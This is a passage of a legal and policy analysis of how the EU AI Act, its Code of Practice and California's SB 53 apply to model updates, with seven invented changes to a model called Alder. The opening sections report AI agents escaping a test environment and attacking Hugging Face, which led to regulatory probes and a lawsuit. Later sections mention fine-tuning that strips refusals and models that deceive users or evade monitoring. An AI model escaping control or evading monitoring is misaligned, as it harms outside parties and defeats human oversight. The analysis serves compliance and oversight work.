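Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can apply the AI Act to these incidents, since the Act regulates models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this happened with Hugging Face.

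The official's position is easy to understand but hard to derive from the Act. A model that escapes and attacks a company has had an effect in the market, but its developer has not offered it to anyone, so the developer could reasonably argue that the accident was not a commercial release.

The Commission has a stronger argument if OpenAI made its experimental versions by further training a model it had already released. The lifecycle rule would then arguably have extended OpenAI's duties for that model to the tests from the beginning, though the official did not go that far. This argument would not cover a model from a new pre-training run that OpenAI had never released, so whether the Act applied could depend on how OpenAI made each version.

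OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, and so promised to develop and use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The AI Office can therefore ask whether they kept that promise. But the Code is voluntary, and a signatory could argue that breaking it is not unlawful where the Act doesn't apply.

Press reports have described the Office's inquiry as an investigation. For example, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that the first actions are always requests for information and that opening investigations is also possible.

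### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California went further than the EU in the same months. Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta says developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, during testing and development or after release. OpenAI told CBS News that it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

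On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

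Bonta claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, even though it assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. The Midas Project made a similar charge in February about the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a court accepts this kind of claim, a developer that loosens its controls during testing would have to check whether its public statements are still true, even if the released model stays the same.

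Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has obstructed the investigation. According to his complaint, the company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, and to a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

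The cover page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the unfair competition law also prohibits unlawful business practices and can let the state rely on violations of other statutes. But citing the other two laws makes sense for incidents that happened before release, when SB 53 requires no transparency report. Besides a fine, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes as risky.

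## Seven changes tested against all the rules

In 2026, regulators asked OpenAI and Anthropic about releases and tests that had already happened. A developer planning an update has to answer similar questions in advance, under several sets of rules. The seven invented changes below show how often the answers differ from one set of rules to another.

Unless stated otherwise, each change applies to Alder as released on 1 June 2027, when it was a chat assistant with no tools. It took 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and its Model Report lists a hacking score of 5% and a limit of 12%. Its developer has signed the Code, sells Alder in the EU and California, and earns more than $500 million a year.

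1. The developer does more reinforcement learning, which raises the hacking score to 14%.
2. The developer adds a browser and code execution without changing the parameters. A quick test with both tools gives a score of 13%.
3. The developer sells a mode with ten times the inference compute. A quick test gives a score of 8%.
4. The developer offers vetted security firms a version with the same parameters and fewer safeguards, which no longer refuses hacking requests.
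5. A brokerage fine-tunes Alder with 2% of its training compute, and the new version gives reckless advice on subjects unrelated to finance.
6. A software company retrains Elm, whose parameters are public, with 60% of Elm's training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells the result in the EU.
7. The developer trains Alder further, raising its hacking score to 14%, but lets only its own staff use the stronger version.

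The table gives a verdict for each change and, in brackets, how certain it is. Certainty is high if the text mentions the change or the answer follows from a number. It is medium if one answer fits the text better but a lawyer could reasonably defend another. It is low if the answer depends mostly on how a court would read an undefined phrase. The earlier sections on downstream modifiers, Model Reports and California explain the tests.

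| Change | EU guidelines: does anyone become a new provider? | EU: is a full assessment due? | SB 53: is a published report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reinforcement learning | No (high) | Yes, before release (high) | Yes (high) |
| 2. Browser and code execution | No (high) | Yes, before release (high) | Probably (medium) |
| 3. Ten times the inference compute | No (high) | Probably not before release, but the next six-monthly update must cover it (medium) | Probably not (low) |
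| 4. Fewer safeguards for vetted firms | No (high) | Yes, before release, unless the Model Report already covers this version (medium) | Probably (low) |
| 5. Customer's fine-tuning | Probably not (medium) | Only if the shift affects a systemic risk and exceeds what the developer allowed for (medium) | Probably not (medium) |
| 6. Elm retrained with 60% | Yes, the software company (high) | Yes, by the software company (high); probably not by Elm's original provider (medium) | No, because both versions of Elm are too small (high) |
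| 7. Stronger version for staff only | No (high) | Yes, but the updated report may follow later (medium) | No, but the state receives a summary of any risk assessment (high) |

### Updates to the public product

Under the guidelines, the model is still Alder after any of the first four changes, because the developer made them itself. The differences in outcome come from the Code and SB 53.

The reinforcement learning is the easiest case. The score of 14% exceeds the limit in the Model Report, so the developer's own justification no longer holds. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning as a kind of material modification, and a score that has almost tripled would make the old summary of catastrophic risk misleading. If the score had risen only to 6%, both conclusions would be much less certain.

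The browser and code execution also put Alder over the limit, and the European Commission's Code lists additional tools as a reason for an update.

Earlier tests could have covered the change only if they tested both tools together. A test of code execution on a computer without internet access, for example, would not show what Alder does when it can download attack software or when a web page contains instructions written to mislead it.

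California probably requires a new report, because the last one described the intended uses of a chat assistant and did not consider what Alder could do on a computer. The main doubt is whether adding tools counts as modifying a model, an example of the unclear boundary between models and systems that Sun and colleagues describe.

The extra inference compute is a closer call. In theory, ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would produce at least one success about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), well above the developer's 20% risk tier. So the developer can't assume the new mode is safe just because the parameters haven't changed. But the quick test gave 8%, and the developer set its 12% limit to allow for outside researchers scoring 1.4 times as high. Even with that increase, Alder would score about 11%, still under the limit.

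Under the narrow reading of Measure 7.6, a change matters only if it gives reason to doubt the justification, so the developer could launch the mode without a full assessment, but the broad reading would require one first. The verdict in the table follows the narrow reading, so it depends heavily on the quality of the quick test. If the test included only short exercises, it would miss the long tasks where extra compute might help Alder most.

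The new mode doesn't change Alder's languages, types of output or intended uses, so under SB 53 only a change in catastrophic risk would clearly make the old report inaccurate. The developer would need to test the mode to learn whether that risk had changed, but SB 53 doesn't require the test.

### Fewer safeguards for vetted users

A version that no longer refuses hacking requests is not a new model. The Code's glossary says one model may have versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations". The Model Report must describe each version the developer offers or plans to offer, including how its safeguards and risks differ. If the June report already covered a version for vetted firms, the developer can release it without updating the report.

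If the report didn't cover that version, the examples in Measure 7.6 are less helpful than usual, because they mention changes in capabilities, propensities and affordances but not in safeguards. The measure's opening sentence does cover this case, because a justification that relied on refusals no longer holds for a version without them.

The full assessment could be fairly quick, because the developer should already know what Alder can do when it doesn't refuse. The Code requires that evaluation teams have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It also requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when evaluators draw out everything the model can do.

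The change raises the new question of whether vetting can replace the refusals. In principle it can, because the Code lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard. The developer would have to assess whether a criminal could pose as a security firm, whether someone could steal a vetted firm's account, and how quickly it would notice either.

Under section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), giving vetted firms a model to use is a deployment, because the firms are third parties. The section's exception covers only access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A firm that uses Alder to look for flaws in a bank's network is evaluating the network, not Alder, so the exception doesn't apply.

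It is much less certain that removing a safeguard "substantially modifies" Alder. The transparency report must list "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses", and the developer could argue that special terms for a few firms are not generally applicable. But SB 53 is meant to give the public accurate information about catastrophic risk, and a version that carries out hacking requests is clearly relevant to that risk. A cautious developer would publish a short report.

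### What the developer should have foreseen about fine-tuning

The brokerage used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a third of Alder's training compute. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100 processor, that would still take about 2.4 million processor hours and cost roughly $5 million at $2 per processor hour.

If the brokerage fine-tuned Alder through an API, the developer controls the altered parameters and probably counts as the one who made the change. If the brokerage holds its own copy, the brokerage made the change. If it knows Alder's training compute, its threshold is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its fine-tuning used well below that amount. If it can neither find out nor estimate that figure, a substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies. Its fine-tuning exceeds that threshold, so it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

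When customers fine-tune Alder through an API, the better reading of the Code is that the developer should assess the fine-tuning service as a whole and check individual versions more lightly. In the Code's glossary, "model" in risk assessment generally refers to the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. One brokerage's version is probably none of these. Treating every customer's version as a deliberate change to Alder would also mean a full assessment before the developer hands over each one, which seems excessive.

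How much the developer should have foreseen depends on what changed:

- Loss of refusals is plainly foreseeable. The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks both in its rule on safeguards and in its rule on testing them.
- A broad change in behaviour after narrow training is also foreseeable, at least as a possibility. Researchers had already produced it with risky financial advice. The developer could not have known exactly what this brokerage's data would do, but it could have fine-tuned Alder on similar data and measured the result.
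- A new expert skill learned from private data is much harder to foresee, because the developer may have nothing comparable to test with.

The developer should therefore have attacked its own fine-tuning service before offering it, with harmful data as well as ordinary customer data. It could also run a short behavioural test on every customised version before the customer receives it. Screening the uploaded data would help but would not catch everything, because training on harmless-looking numbers can pass on misalignment. The Model Report should state what the developer assumed about customers' fine-tuning, because the Code requires the report to explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model.

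If the brokerage's version stays within the range that the developer measured, the existing justification holds. If the shift is much worse than that, the developer has evidence that its assessment was inaccurate. To require an update, the shift must also affect a systemic risk. Reckless advice about camping equipment could injure someone, but it probably wouldn't require one. A version that deceives its users or tries to avoid monitoring would raise the question of loss of control, which is a systemic risk.

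When brokerages have their own copies of the model, the developer may not learn of such a shift. The Code requires signatories to make it easier for downstream modifiers to report serious incidents, but a modifier below the threshold has no duty as a model provider to report a change in behaviour.

In California, the brokerage has used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer probably owes no report either, because "deploy" includes making a model available to third parties for modification. On that reading, the developer deployed Alder once, and the brokerage then modified it as the deployment allowed. A developer that does the fine-tuning itself and hands back a very different model would have a weaker argument that it owes no report.

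### Two companies with duties for one model family

The software company that retrains Elm becomes a provider under the one-third test because its reported compute share is 60%. If both compute estimates were wrong by the full 30% in the directions that most favour the company, the true share would be just over 32%, below the threshold, but the company must rely on its best estimate.

The company must meet the systemic-risk duties for the whole modified model, even if it has not signed the Code. If it has signed and keeps the new parameters private, it may need to protect them against theft. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model if at least one model with public parameters is more capable. The company would therefore lose this exemption if retraining made Elm more capable than every model with public parameters.

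Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the downstream modifier and the original provider may both have to comply. Their duties cover different models, so Elm's original provider remains responsible for Elm but does not have to assess the software company's version.

That protection has limits. Suppose the software company publishes its training data and methods, and other people then achieve most of the same gain in hacking with 10^24 FLOP, or 2% of Elm's compute. Elm's provider would know of a modification that needs little compute and that its assessment had not covered. If the provider has signed the Code, it would have grounds to update its Model Report.

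Elm doesn't bring either company under SB 53, because the original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the retrained version took 8 × 10^25 in total, both below 10^26. If the software company instead retrained an open model that had taken more than about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, using 60% as much compute, the retraining alone would take more than 10^26 and the company would become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a transparency report, though with less than $500 million in revenue it could leave out any risk assessment.

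### A stronger version inside the company

The hacking score of 14% undermines the Model Report whether or not customers can use the new version. The developer may finish updating the report after its staff start using that version, but before they start, it needs at least a reasoned decision that the risks are acceptable.

Under the Code, a signatory's own use counts as "use" of the model. In its Model Report, the signatory must describe the versions it uses as well as those it sells, and how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The stronger Alder would therefore also have to appear in the next six-monthly update, even though no customer has access to it.

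Some internal uses may bring back the stricter deadline. The European Commission's guidelines give two examples of internal use that counts as placing a model on the market: use in processes essential to providing a product or service to others, and use in processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the stronger Alder answered customer complaints or screened the developer's job applicants, the developer could hardly treat it as purely internal. The examples concern a model's first placing on the market, so they would apply to a later change only by analogy, but a careful developer would still finish the assessment before using the model in these ways.

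California requires no public report because nothing has reached a third party. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its own framework determines whether it must do one. If the developer committed to a new assessment in its framework, failing to do it violates SB 53. A developer with few commitments may have little to send the state.

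### Where nobody must reassess, and where nobody must test

The largest gap concerns small modifications of open models. A programmer who removes Elm's refusals with 10^20 FLOP and publishes the result is neither a provider under the Commission's compute criterion nor a frontier developer under SB 53. If Elm's provider tested a version without refusals before publishing the parameters, its justification still holds and it has nothing to update. No one then has to examine the modified version that people are downloading. This is much more worrying if the original assessment was poor or the programmer also taught Elm something new.

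If Alder's developer sells only in the United States, the reinforcement learning would still require a transparency report, but SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must disclose even less, and none of the basic facts it has to publish would show that the hacking score had risen from 5% to 14%.

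The EU rules have the opposite weakness, since the developer may not have to publish its test results. A developer that sells in both places must meet both sets of duties, and its California report can use the tests it ran for the EU.

### A decision procedure

A compliance or safety team could use the following procedure for each planned change. It assumes the company has signed the Code. A company that has not would replace the fourth step with its own published or documented trigger.

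1. Describe the new version: its parameters, tools, scaffolding, inference compute, safeguards and intended users. Compare it with the last fully assessed version, even if there have been several releases since.
2. Establish who made the change. If another company did, calculate its compute as a share of the original's for the EU, and check whether its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations for California.
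3. Establish who will use the version. Customers, vetted firms, outside evaluators and staff can all lead to different duties or deadlines.
4. Check the conditions listed in the Model Report and the grounds in Measure 7.6. Then ask whether the change weakens any safeguard on which the justification relies.
5. Run light tests with the tools and compute that users will have. Include a test of behaviour and a test of the safeguards as well as the dangerous capabilities.
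6. Require a full assessment if a result passes a limit, a listed condition has occurred, or the change creates a new way to cause serious harm that the earlier assessment did not cover. If a result is unclear, test that risk more deeply before deciding.
7. Decide separately whether California requires a report. Apply the criterion in the company's own framework, then ask whether the last report would now mislead a reader. If the answer is doubtful, publish, because a report costs little compared with a dispute.
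8. Have someone outside the product team approve the decision. Under the Code, one way to allocate responsibility is to give an executive who doesn't run research or product development the job of monitoring risk management.

The order of the fifth and sixth steps matters because a team that decides a change is minor before choosing the tests will probably choose tests that confirm it. Setting the limits before anyone sees the results makes that harder.

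### The record, including a decision not to reassess

Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, integration into AI systems, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the Code. These records can be in several places, as long as signatories can compile them on request.

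A decision not to reassess is a key decision if the company relies on it to release a new version. But the rule on keeping documentation for ten years appears before the paragraph on key decisions, so it is unclear whether it covers them. The ten years also start when the model first goes on the market, which for Alder was 1 June 2027. Read literally, the rule could allow the developer to discard the documentation of a 2036 update in June 2037. Keeping each decision and its test results for ten years from the date of the decision would be safer.

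California requires much less. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 contains no general duty to record why an update did not need a report. The developer would still want such a record if the Attorney General asked why it had not issued a report.

The example below records the decision to launch the mode with ten times the inference compute.

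| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Date and change | 4 October 2027: new mode with ten times the inference compute, same parameters, no tools |
| Baseline | The version fully assessed before release on 1 June 2027 |
| Test | 1,100 attempts at the hacking exercises, including long ones; score 8%, give or take 1.6 points |
| Limit | 12%, set in the Model Report before the test |
| Other checks | No material change in biology scores, honesty, refusals or account monitoring |
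| EU decision | No full assessment before launch, because the justification still holds; the team relies on the narrow reading of Measure 7.6 |
| California decision | No new report, because the last one is still accurate about uses, restrictions and catastrophic risk |
| Disagreement | One evaluator wanted to test the mode with a stronger scaffold |
| Approval | Head of risk management, who has no product role |
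| Reopen if | The score exceeds 12%, the developer adds tools, or a public scaffold greatly improves similar models |
| Next step | Full assessment for the six-monthly update due on 1 December 2027 |

The company should keep a record of the evaluator's objection even though it didn't change the decision. If a stronger scaffold later raises the score to 15%, the record will show that the company knew this could happen and what it planned to do. The company should also keep samples of Alder's answers and the exact version it tested, so that the AI Office or an outside evaluator can check the 8% score.
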